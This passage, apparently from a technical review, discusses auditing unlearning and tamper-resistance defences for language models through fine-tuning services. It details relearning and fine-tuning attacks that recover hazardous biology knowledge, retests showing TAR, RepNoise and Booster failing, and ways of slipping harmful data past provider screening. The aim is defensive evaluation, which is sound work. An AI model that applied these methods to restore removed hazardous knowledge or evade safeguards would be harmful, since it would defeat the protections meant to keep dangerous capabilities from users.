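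For TAR, a LoRA-only service might expose a weakness that some full fine-tuning attacks would miss. The reverse is more worrying for an auditor, because a defence could block LoRA but fail against full fine-tuning. It seems easy to build such a defence by accident. A developer who simulates attackers during training may well simulate LoRA attacks because they take less compute, and then check the result through the company's own LoRA service. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* tested its own defence in a way that would have revealed this failure, and did not find it. However, most unlearning methods include no training against attackers, and they tend to fail against any competent fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, was robust to full fine-tuning.

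### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a more general account of the difference. The company had a commercial interest in the answer, since it launched its LoRA training service days later, but it described its experiments in detail. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate for each condition. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much per example as full fine-tuning and reached the same final performance.

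Three conditions matter for an audit.

- **The adapter needs enough room for the data.** With too low a rank, training follows the same curve as full fine-tuning for a while and then slows down. It doesn't stop at a fixed floor, so more steps still help, but each step achieves less.
- **The adapters should cover the feed-forward matrices.** Adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse, even with as many parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters at rank 256 (250 million parameters) lost to feed-forward adapters at rank 128 (240 million).
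- **The learning rate should be about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.** For runs of under about 100 steps, early evidence pointed to fifteen times. *B* starts at zero, so changes to *A* have almost no effect until *B* has grown, and a short run needs a higher rate to compensate.

In Thinking Machines' experiments, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help. Full-4's single step on a batch of 64 is therefore a poor choice for a LoRA service. An auditor would do better to train on the same 64 examples in small batches over several passes, which the managed APIs allow.

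The first condition can be used to estimate roughly whether a relearning attack would fill an adapter. Thinking Machines treats one bit per token as a typical upper estimate of the information in training text, and wants the adapter to have more parameters than bits to learn. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about three million parameters, so dividing the number of training tokens by three million gives the lowest rank with enough capacity for this model.

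| Training text | Tokens, at most | Lowest rank with enough room |
|---|---|---|
| 64 examples in Che and colleagues | 33,000 | 1 |
| 400 examples in Che and colleagues | 205,000 | 1 |
| Longest attack in O'Brien and colleagues | 300 million | 100 |
| Longest code training in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* | 20 billion | 6,700 |

The last figure is higher than 4,096, the highest rank that these matrices can have, so no adapter would be large enough by this measure. That fits the 2024 finding that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning on very large datasets. The estimate counts the information needed to memorize the text word for word, so it is too high for a model that only has to learn the general content. Thinking Machines says it cannot yet predict exactly where LoRA falls behind.

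Reinforcement learning needs even less adapter capacity, because each attempt's score provides roughly one bit of information. In one experiment with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, the scores provided about 320,000 bits in total, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The adapter therefore probably doesn't limit an auditor who uses a service's reinforcement tuning, but other obstacles remain, such as a model that never produces a correct answer to reward.

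### What a LoRA-only service costs an auditor

When unlearning is shallow and the knowledge is still in the weights, a LoRA-only service probably limits an auditor little. The attack has to change the model's behavior on only one subject. Tens of thousands of tokens are enough for that, and they fit in the smallest adapter any service offers. Google's limit of 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash would not restrict the attack if that number is a LoRA rank. In experiments careful enough to compare the two methods, LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning. However, no study has measured the remaining gap on a large closed model, and Che and colleagues' experiments covered only one eight-billion-parameter model.

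LoRA falls further behind full fine-tuning if the provider sets up the adapter badly for relearning. Google doesn't disclose where it places its adapters. If they cover only the attention layers, relearning could be slow enough to look like successful removal. Customers can't change the placement, and raising the learning-rate multiplier makes up for only some of the slowdown.

The adapter directly affects an audit of knowledge that an attacker would have to teach the model again, because the auditor is measuring how much work that takes. O'Brien and colleagues removed hazardous biology from the training data before they trained their models, so there was little hidden knowledge to find. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than any earlier study in their comparison had tried. At rank 16, an adapter on an eight-billion-parameter model has about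 48 million parameters, a sixth of what the rough calculation calls for. Training would probably slow down before it had used all the data, and the auditor would overestimate the work needed by an attacker who can train every parameter.

The size of that error depends on the attacker. Thinking Machines notes that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerator chips as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. Someone with a modest budget and the stolen weights of a very large model would probably also use LoRA, so a LoRA audit would be a fair imitation of their attack. A government laboratory or a rival company could afford full fine-tuning, and the audit would overstate the protection against them.

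## Experiments varying learning rate, training setup and number of steps

Besides the adapter, an attack configuration includes the learning rate schedule, the training program and even the order of the training examples. These choices have determined whether a published defence looked strong or weak.

### How a defence can depend on the attacker's settings

If the learning rate is too low or the run too short, training stops before the suppressed knowledge returns. If the rate is too high, training damages the model, which may then score near chance on everything and appear to have lost the knowledge.

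TAR, the defence that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attackers, seems to owe much of its protection to this kind of breakage. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss while fine-tuning a TAR-protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In two attacks taken from the TAR paper, extremely large gradients made the loss jump during the first few steps. The researchers suspect that these steps changed the parameters so much that the model broke before it could relearn anything.

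Qi and colleagues then modified one of the TAR paper's attacks. They lengthened its warm-up, the period in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its full value, from 30 steps to 100, and lowered the rate gradually afterwards. The loss now fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack consistently recovered most of the model's WMDP-Bio score. The new version used the same training data and about the same computation, roughly 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

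The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so an audit that ran only the original attack could have reported that the knowledge was gone. The TAR paper tested many attackers, but not this schedule. An auditor needs to search over settings, because a single standard attack may be one that the defence stops.

### Two published safeguards, retested

Qi and colleagues examined a second safeguard, RepNoise, from a 2024 paper by Rosati and colleagues. It pushes the model's internal representations of harmful questions towards random noise. The RepNoise paper reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues' RepNoise experiments concern harmful answers in general, and only their TAR experiments test removed knowledge.

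The original RepNoise code fed the examples to the model in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling, kept the other attack settings and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range of the new ones. But at two of the three learning rates, the protected model's answers after the most successful of the five runs were about as harmful as the undefended model's after the same attack.

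TAR's code was set to shuffle the data, but a software library apparently turned shuffling off. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data beforehand and repeated three of the TAR paper's attacks five times each. All three used full fine-tuning on the forget set for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. The undefended model scored 71% on WMDP-Bio and the protected model 28% before any attack.

| Attack on TAR | Score in the TAR paper | Recovery fraction | Best of five new runs | Recovery fraction |
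|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 32 | Near chance | About 0 | Above 60% | Above 0.74 |
| Batch of 64 | About 45% | About 0.4 | Above 60% | Above 0.74 |
| Batch of 64, 30-step warm-up | Near chance | About 0 | Above 60% | Above 0.74 |

Here too, the TAR paper's scores fell within the range of the five new runs. The paper had reported a single run, though results vary widely between runs. An auditor who runs an attack only once also risks getting an unrepresentative result. If an attack succeeds in 40% of runs, one run misses the hidden knowledge 60% of the time, while five runs all miss it only 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

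The training program also affected the results. The RepNoise code computed the loss on every token, including the question and the filler that pads short examples to equal length. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, keeping the learning rates and data the same but computing the loss only on the replies. With this trainer, the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as the undefended one, and the results varied less from run to run. Against TAR, the Hugging Face trainer also made the attacks more stable and generally more successful.

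Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA, with the other settings unchanged, broke most of TAR's protection. The TAR paper had reported this result, but its main table gave the average over all its simulated attackers. Qi and colleagues counted 28 attackers in biosecurity, only two of which used LoRA. Suppose 26 attackers leave a model at 28% and two raise it to 65%. The average is 30.6%, which makes the defence look almost completely successful, even though either LoRA attack recovers most of the knowledge.

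Using the longer warm-up, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on its retain set, the harmless biology text that unlearning was supposed to leave alone. WMDP-Bio accuracy largely recovered under both training programs, which suggests that most of the hazardous facts were still in the weights.

The way the examiner asks the questions can also change the result. An earlier version of the TAR model scored about 25% when the examiner gave it plain questions and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies, the model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. The later version of TAR did not have this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to ordinary biology questions.

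A customer of a managed API can deal with some of these problems by rerunning the job with the training examples reordered, which gives a new random draw, and by phrasing each question in several ways. But OpenAI and Google don't document the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule, so an auditor can't tell whether a job started with a low learning rate. A commercial trainer has to work on many customers' data, so it probably includes some protection against unstable starts. If so, a managed service might break TAR more reliably than the code in the TAR paper did, but nobody has published that comparison.

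### A search over 40 settings for each attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) included a search over training settings as part of its test. It applied a common set of attacks and measurements to 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack. Seven of the nine attacks were malicious. They included full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful examples, the same kind of training in French, three variants that also teach the model to respond to a jailbreak, and an attack on the model's internal representations. The other two fine-tuned the model on ordinary book text, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, to represent customers who weaken a safeguard by accident.

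The researchers ran 40 trials of each of the eight fine-tuning attacks on each of 21 models, for a total of 6,720 fine-tuning runs. Each trial used a different combination of learning rate, number of steps, learning-rate schedule and prompt format, and the LoRA attacks also varied the rank. The learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and the step counts from 16 to 1,024. A search program used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. The attack on internal representations used one fixed setting because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

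The score is StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model complies with harmful requests in specific and convincing detail. It measures whether the model refuses, not whether it has lost knowledge. A model that refuses to explain something may still know it, while an unlearned model is supposed to lack the knowledge, so the harmfulness scores can't be read as recovery fractions. Hossain and colleagues say they did not study defences that rely on ignorance. For a relearning audit, their study is useful mainly as evidence about how to search and about what weak tests miss.

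The search could easily select attacks that ruin the model, so Hossain and colleagues discarded any trial in which a model lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, and kept the most harmful of the rest. Without this rule, the winning full fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's score from 59% to 18%. A relearning audit should probably check for such damage with more than one test of general ability, because the damage can differ greatly between tests. Qi and colleagues found that TAR itself lowered accuracy from 66% to 55% on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and from 74% to 5% on school mathematics problems.

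With the rule in place, at least one attack on each of the 21 models reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 across the models and LoRA averaged 0.81. This agrees with the earlier evidence that attackers lose little when a service offers only LoRA, at least for removing refusals. In smaller searches of 30 trials, LoRA attacks reached 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so their size didn't protect them.

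Hossain and colleagues ran 70 LoRA trials on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the usual optimizer, AdamW, and another 70 in which the search could also choose either of two alternatives. The extra choices didn't produce a stronger attack, and the best runs still used AdamW. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 did strengthen the attack, increasing its score from about 0.63 to about 0.70. A managed API that doesn't disclose its optimizer may therefore be a minor problem for an auditor if the provider uses a standard one. However, the experiment used an ordinary model, and a defence like TAR may be much more sensitive to the choice of optimizer.

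### A weak attack and a strong attack on the same defences

Many of the defences in the study had looked good in earlier tests, including Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning will improve its harmful answers less. Hossain and colleagues' own version of Booster cut the StrongREJECT score after a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03. They then applied Booster and six other defences to three newer models, using the settings the defences' inventors recommended, and ran the full searches. Booster's average score under the malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. None of the seven defences withstood the whole set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

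Some of these defences were designed against a weaker attacker, so the researchers also built a weakened LoRA attack that ran for at most 64 steps on training data that was only 2% harmful. They found the best version of this attack on each undefended model with 40 trials. They then tuned the settings of two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR, to minimize the damage from that one attack. They searched again for the best weakened attack and the best full-strength attack on each defended model.

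| Defence and model | Weakened attack, default defence settings | Weakened attack, tuned defence settings | Full-strength LoRA attack, either settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.82 or more |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.82 or more |
| TAR variant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.82 or more |

Hossain and colleagues present the fall from 0.56 to 0.07 as the gain from tuning Booster. The 0.56 therefore appears to be the score of a model that already had Booster with its default settings, not of an undefended model, although they don't spell this out. The comparison between 0.07 and 0.82 matters more for an auditor. Both scores come from Qwen3-8B with the tuned version of Booster, and both are the results of a new search.

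The two attacks differed in both the number of steps and the proportion of harmful data, so the experiment can't separate these effects. If the weakened attack also used batches of 16, its 64 steps covered 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. The full-strength attack could run for 1,024 steps on entirely harmful data, or 16,384 examples counting repeats.

This is a case of the gap between *S*, the configurations a restricted tester may use, and *W*, those open to someone with the weights. The 40 trials inside the weak set did not show what the strong set would do. The researchers also chose the defence settings that did best against one weak attack. If a developer likewise adjusts a model until it passes a test on its own service, an outside auditor who then uses that service only repeats the test.

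The weakened attack runs for only 64 steps, far fewer than any managed service allows. Its small share of harmful data is more realistic, because an attacker might hide a few harmful examples among harmless ones to get past a provider's screening.

### How many steps an attack needs

Developers often describe a defence by the amount of fine-tuning it withstands. The TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues broke the defence in 1,000. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while the best result that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred steps. Standard safety training and unlearning have consistently failed within dozens of steps.

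That comparison mixes examples and steps. A test on 10,000 examples takes 2,500 steps with a batch size of four, as in the RepNoise experiments, but only about 156 steps with a batch size of 64. Some of the apparent drop from thousands to hundreds could therefore come from the change of unit. Part of the drop is real, because TAR's claim and its retest both counted steps. An audit report should give the number of steps, the batch size and the total tokens.

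The strongest claim comes from "Deep Ignorance", in which O'Brien and colleagues reported that models trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues were discussing defences added after pretraining when they made their remark about outside testers, so it neither contradicts nor confirms this result. Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers, and the 10,000 steps come from the inventors' own tests. Step counts from such tests later shrank for other defences. Filtering may still last longer than those defences, because it leaves little knowledge in the model to uncover.

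Filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues add that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes the cases hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues' models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. A relearning audit wouldn't detect this, because it tests only knowledge stored in the weights.

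These results suggest that an auditor should record the score at several points during a run. If a model holds suppressed knowledge, its score on held-out questions will probably rise within tens or hundreds of steps. If the developer filtered the data thoroughly, the score should rise slowly, and mostly on questions that the training text covers. A single measurement after a very long run could miss this difference, and could also understate the recovery, since Hu and colleagues found that more steps do not always recover more knowledge.

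Managed services can handle runs of this length, but the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues, at 300 million tokens, would be harder to reproduce. At about four characters per token, that much English text takes up 1.2 gigabytes, slightly more than the one-gigabyte file limit that Google set for the Gemini 2.5 models. An auditor could split the text between two jobs by continuing from the first tuned model, if the service offers that.

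Step counts are also a poor measure of how hard an attack is in practice. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and it is unclear whether the difficulty of finding good training data would slow attackers down. Qi and colleagues suggest more modest claims, such as the rating for home safes that certifies a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly list the training methods, data and number of steps that a model withstood.

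Limiting the number of fine-tuning steps doesn't prevent attacks that need no fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, report that such attacks raised success rates against two defences, one of them TAR, to between 16% and 96%. Without an attack, the rates on an eight-billion-parameter model were 5% or less, except for TAR on one benchmark, where the rate was already 29%. These experiments measured whether models comply with harmful requests, so they don't show that unlearned knowledge would return as easily.

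### What 40 trials would cost on a managed API

Suppose an auditor repeats the search by Hossain and colleagues through a managed API that lets users set the number of epochs, batch size and learning-rate multiplier, as OpenAI's does. Each of the search's 40 trials needs its own fine-tuning job. The times below assume that each job takes 15 minutes, like OpenAI's small sample job, and that the service runs one job at a time, the minimum Google guarantees. A real audit with several hundred examples would probably take longer.

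| Plan | Jobs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One search of 40 settings | 40 | 10 hours |
| One search, then four repeats of the five best settings | 60 | 15 hours |
| The same plan with three different training sets | 180 | 45 hours |
| Five runs of every setting in one search | 200 | 50 hours |
| Eight attacks with 40 settings each | 320 | 80 hours |

The second plan is a reasonable minimum, since it repeats runs where repetition is most likely to matter. It could miss a setting that works only occasionally and failed on its first run. Testing a control model that never held the knowledge would double the number of jobs, and the provider would have to offer that model on the service.

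Scoring each tuned model on Deeb and Roger's 157 held-out questions and the 560 MMLU-Pro questions that Hossain and colleagues used takes 717 answers, or 28,680 for the 40 jobs. OpenAI saves copies of the model from the last three epochs, so an auditor could score up to 120 models from the same 40 jobs and learn more about training length without paying for more training.

An auditor with the weights can run the same 40 trials without a queue. Casper and colleagues give a figure of tens of dollars for a run of thousands of steps, so the search would cost between several hundred and a few thousand dollars. Neither this search nor the one through the API seems too expensive for a serious audit.

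The managed API's main disadvantage is that the customer can vary fewer settings. Hossain and colleagues varied five settings in their LoRA search, and this customer can directly vary only two of them, the learning rate and the number of steps. The customer can also change the batch size, which Hossain and colleagues fixed at 16. The provider sets the rank and the learning-rate schedule, and a longer search can't make up for that.

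Even within the available settings, 40 trials may not be enough. If the auditor picks settings at random and 5% of them would recover the knowledge, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If only 2% would work, it falls to 55%. A search program that uses the results of earlier trials can do better when scores improve gradually towards the best setting, but those results provide little guidance if almost every trial fails.

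Searching also creates an error in the opposite direction, because the auditor reports the highest of many noisy scores. A model that guesses on 157 four-option questions scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the errors in 40 trials were independent, the best trial would score about 32% by luck. With the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, luck would add less than three points. An auditor with a small set of questions can avoid the problem by choosing the best configuration on half of them and reporting its score on the other half.

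## Training data limits and the provider's own safeguards

Before a fine-tuning job starts, the provider screens the uploaded training data and can reject the job. Whether this data moderation blocks an honest audit depends on what kind of text brings the forgotten knowledge back.

Relearning experiments have used three kinds of data: part of the forget set, public text on a related subject, and unrelated text. Moderation mainly affects the forget set, and only when the developer removed something hazardous. A harmful-content filter is unlikely to reject questions about invented novelists, but biology is harder to judge. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from the papers behind their test questions, all of which are in PubMed, a public index of medical research. An auditor who uploaded only published science could therefore still look like an attacker.

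### Relearning from part of the forget set

Hu and colleagues designed their experiments so that the training text never contained the test answers. One experiment used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about fictitious authors and then has to forget some of those facts. They made Phi-1.5, a small open model, forget 200 question-and-answer pairs on ten of these authors. To do this they used gradient ascent, which reverses normal training by raising the model's loss on the chosen text.

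For relearning, the unlearned model was fine-tuned with LoRA on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, then asked for the author's other books. For example, the training data named one author's "Promise by the Seine" but not his or her other book, "Le Petit Sultan". Before relearning, the model called the second book "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of relearning, it answered "Le Petit Sultan".

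The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning. Longer unlearning made the titles harder to recover. On a model that had undergone 30 steps of unlearning, the success rate was 40% after 30 steps of relearning, 30% after 48 steps and 20% after 60. As a control, Hu and colleagues trained the original Phi-1.5, which had never been trained on text about the authors, on the same relearning data, and it never produced a missing title.

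Success fell for every version of the unlearned model once relearning passed 40 steps. The longer runs seem to have overfitted. After 48 steps, the model that had correctly answered "Le Petit Sultan" answered "Promise by the River Algiers" instead, which resembles the title in its training data. The test covers only ten authors, so one author may account for a ten-point change, but the same decline at every level of unlearning is unlikely to be chance.

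On a managed API, the customer sets the length of a job in epochs and can train past the point of peak recovery. If the relearning file held 80 pairs and recovery peaked at 40 steps with a batch size of eight, the peak would come after four epochs. A ten-epoch job would overshoot it, and a service that keeps only the last three copies of the model would discard the best one. An auditor should therefore run short jobs as well as long ones. The scoring rule can also hide recovery. Hu and colleagues counted "The Whispering Heart" as a failure because the real title was "The Whisper of Hearts".

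In a second experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2-7b on the Harry Potter novels, quizzes and fan discussions, then made it forget them by training it on altered versions of the text. For relearning, they used one of the novels with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, then asked questions whose answer was Hermione Granger. After light unlearning, relearning again succeeded more than 70% of the time. Asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After 400 steps of relearning it answered correctly, but after 1,600 steps it answered "Dolores Umbridge", another character.

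Both experiments are feasible on some hosted services. The adapter in the TOFU experiment had rank 8, which is within the published limits for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro if Google's adapter sizes are ranks. The Harry Potter adapter had rank 64, which would exceed Google's limits. Neither training file contains anything dangerous, although a provider might object to a customer uploading a copyrighted novel.

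### Relearning from related public text

Auditors often have none of the forget set because developers keep it private. Hu and colleagues tested this situation with two open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They picked 15 questions that the models had been made to forget. GPT-4 then used public articles to write general background on the organisms, proteins and people in each question, and a second pass removed any passage that gave the answer.

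They then trained the unlearned models on this background text for one or two epochs, with a batch size of four and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Unlike the two experiments above, this one used full fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly show what a LoRA-only service would recover. The models answered 70 questions without seeing the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded each written answer from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after relearning.

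The researchers also applied the unlearning itself through LoRA, which made the models easier to attack. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning.

| Unlearning method, applied with LoRA | Score after unlearning | Score after relearning | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 | 0.83 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 | 0.85 |
| Negative preference optimization | 1.00 | 5.08 | 0.83 |

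Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on text the model should retain. Negative preference optimization treats the text to be forgotten as answers a user has rejected.

Some of these gains may be restored fluency. The unlearned models often produced strings of repeated fragments, which earn the lowest grade, and training on any coherent English might make their answers readable again. A multiple-choice test is less open to this problem because the model only has to rank the options. Hu and colleagues ran one after gradient ascent and varied the relearning text:

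| Relearning text | Accuracy on WMDP questions |
|---|---|
| General background, in English | 47.79% |
| General background, in German | 43.76% |
| Gibberish | 25.05% |
| None | 24.67% |

Zephyr-7B scored 51.77% before unlearning in another of the paper's experiments. If that figure also applies here, the recovery fraction was about 0.85 for the English text, 0.70 for the German text and 0.01 for gibberish. The German result suggests that recovery depends on the meaning of the text, since the English and German versions share few words.

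Related text can recover exact wording too. Hu and colleagues had a Llama-2 chat model memorize eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn them. They then trained it on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4, and gave it the first half of 15 passages to complete. Overlap with the original text rose considerably, most of all in models unlearned with gradient ascent or negative preference optimization, and some passages were completed word for word. The facts alone could not have taught the wording, because a model that had never memorized the paragraphs scored 0.14 on the same measure of overlap both before and after training on the facts.

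No reasonable moderation filter would reject a list of facts about Harry Potter or an encyclopedia-style article about influenza, so moderation probably does little to hinder audits of knowledge closely connected to public text.

### Relearning from unrelated text

The evidence on unrelated text is mixed. The most striking result comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain without the forget set as an exact control. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues trained such models on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and applied a range of unlearning methods to 500 unusual airplane pictures.

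After unlearning, the models classified about half of the forgotten pictures correctly, roughly the same as the control. The researchers then trained them for ten more epochs on the retained pictures alone. For several methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the control stayed at about 50%. Since the extra training included none of the forgotten pictures, those models must have kept what they had learned from them.

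The effect shows up only for unusual pictures, because a model that has never seen a typical airplane picture recognizes it anyway. Recovery was also weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retained pictures with new ones that the model had never trained on, especially if the training set included few or none of the forgotten pictures. An outside auditor of a closed model doesn't have the developer's training data. Much of a language model's training data is on the public web, so the auditor could guess that Wikipedia was included, but could not confirm most other guesses.

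Some language models show a similar pattern. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* includes an experiment on versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology through RMU or ELM, a method that steers the model towards harmless answers. Both models returned to their original WMDP-Bio scores after only 200 steps of training on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU's unlearning procedure also used Wikitext as its retained text, so the RMU result closely resembles the one for the image classifiers.

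Other methods were more resistant. The paper's own method, K-FADE, resisted Wikitext the most of the three, although it too had used Wikitext as its retained text. Fine-tuning on gibberish recovered almost nothing in Hu and colleagues' tests, but gibberish is a poor substitute for ordinary prose. *Beyond Forgetting* also found no recovery from unrelated examples. An auditor should include a run on ordinary text because it costs little and screening won't block it, but should not conclude much if it fails.

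### Where harmless data falls short

Harmless data is likely to miss facts that have few links to anything public. To study this in a simple setting, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common names in which "Mark" sometimes followed "Anthony", made it forget the lists, and retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". They then measured how often the model continued with "Mark".

| Steps of retraining | Pair appeared once in the original data | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
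|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Fine-tuning easily recovers a fact that appeared often in the model's training data alongside familiar material, but it may not recover one that appeared only once. Many of the details that matter most in a dangerous procedure could be rare in the training data, because few documents mention them. An audit that fine-tunes only on general biology might therefore recover the textbook background and miss these details.

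Deeper unlearning also makes harmless data less effective at restoring the removed knowledge. Deeb and Roger's main result came from training on part of the forget set. In the equivalent audit for hazardous biology, the auditor would upload hazardous questions with their answers. If the developer filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data, the audit measures how hard it is to teach the model that subject, so the training file has to cover it.

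In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, better training data alone would not have been enough for the auditor. RMU corrupts one particular layer of the model. Relearning with harmless text raised the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy from 30.86% to 48.12% (a recovery fraction of 0.83), but raised its written-answer score only from 1.89 to 2.24 (0.09). When the researchers set the corrupted layer's weights to zero before relearning, the written-answer score reached 4.84 (0.73), but multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.29% (0.45).

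A customer of a hosted service cannot set a layer to zero, so an auditor who tested only written answers through the service would have wrongly concluded that RMU had removed the knowledge. Training on hazardous text might have recovered the written answers without that edit, but the experiment did not test this. The auditor could reduce this risk by using both kinds of test.

For hazardous subjects, then, an auditor will probably need an exemption from screening. Without one, honest auditors could have a weaker test than dishonest customers, who might get hazardous data past the screening, as researchers have done. An exemption could build on a proposal by Li and colleagues, in which the provider serves the unlearned model to ordinary users and the unrestricted original to approved ones, such as virologists and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). A provider that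 trusts someone with the original model could also let that person fine-tune the unlearned one on hazardous text.

The exemption has to cover the provider's checks after training as well as its checks on uploaded data. A provider can test the finished model and block its use, as OpenAI does after reinforcement tuning, or filter the answers, as Google does with Gemini. Hu and colleagues point out that a simple filter on prompts might defeat their attack, because the attacker has to ask the relearned model a question that the filter could recognize. If every answer is blocked, an auditor can't tell whether the model could have answered correctly.

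### Safeguards applied after training

Moderation happens before training, but the provider can also change the model afterwards. Li and colleagues proposed that providers of closed models apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning job to remove hazardous knowledge, so that the customer can query the model only after unlearning.

Repeating the full unlearning procedure after every job could be expensive. K-FADE offers a cheaper option. Its basic step is

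$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla L_F(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, η is the step size, and ∇L_F is the direction of change that most quickly makes the forget set less likely. The matrix *G* describes how much each possible change in the weights would alter the model's answers on retained text. Multiplying by the inverse of *G* shrinks the parts of the step that would disturb those answers. For a large model, *G* is too big to store, so the method uses a compact approximation.

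The researchers took eight such steps on Zephyr-7B, four for biology and four for cybersecurity. They compared the result with published versions of the same model unlearned with RMU and ELM. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench grades conversation quality out of 10.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.20 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 |
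| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 |

K-FADE suppressed about as much hazardous knowledge as the other methods and caused smaller changes in the model's answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions, but it did not make the model resistant to tampering. The researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model for 200 steps on Wikitext, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set, with every parameter free to change, a batch size of eight and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Nearly all the WMDP-Bio performance returned, although K-FADE resisted relearning from Wikitext better than the other methods did.

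They then added the original unlearning update to the fine-tuned weights again:

$$\theta_{\text{served}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

Suppose unlearning lowered one weight from 2.0 to 1.5, an update of −0.5. A customer's fine-tuning then raises the weight to 1.9. The provider adds −0.5 again and serves the model with a weight of 1.4. To do this, the provider needs only a stored copy of the update, with no training or new forget-set data.

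Reusing the unlearning update lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy again, even for models that had trained on part of the forget set. K-FADE's update worked better for this than RMU's or ELM's. The experiment covers one seven-billion-parameter model and one length of training, so it doesn't show whether the update would keep working if a customer trained for much longer or resumed training from a tuned model. An auditor should try both where the service allows it.

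Re-applying the update may also harm legitimate customers. Li and colleagues found that their unlearning method damaged introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material. When asked how a virus enters a cell, the K-FADE model produced a string of repeated syllables. If a vaccine company tuned such a model on its own manuals, re-applying the update might leave the model unable to discuss them. The provider might therefore re-apply the update only to jobs that look suspicious. An auditor's hazardous file would then trigger the safeguard while a harmless file would not, so the harmless file could appear to recover more of the unlearned knowledge.

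### Passing through the service and failing with the weights

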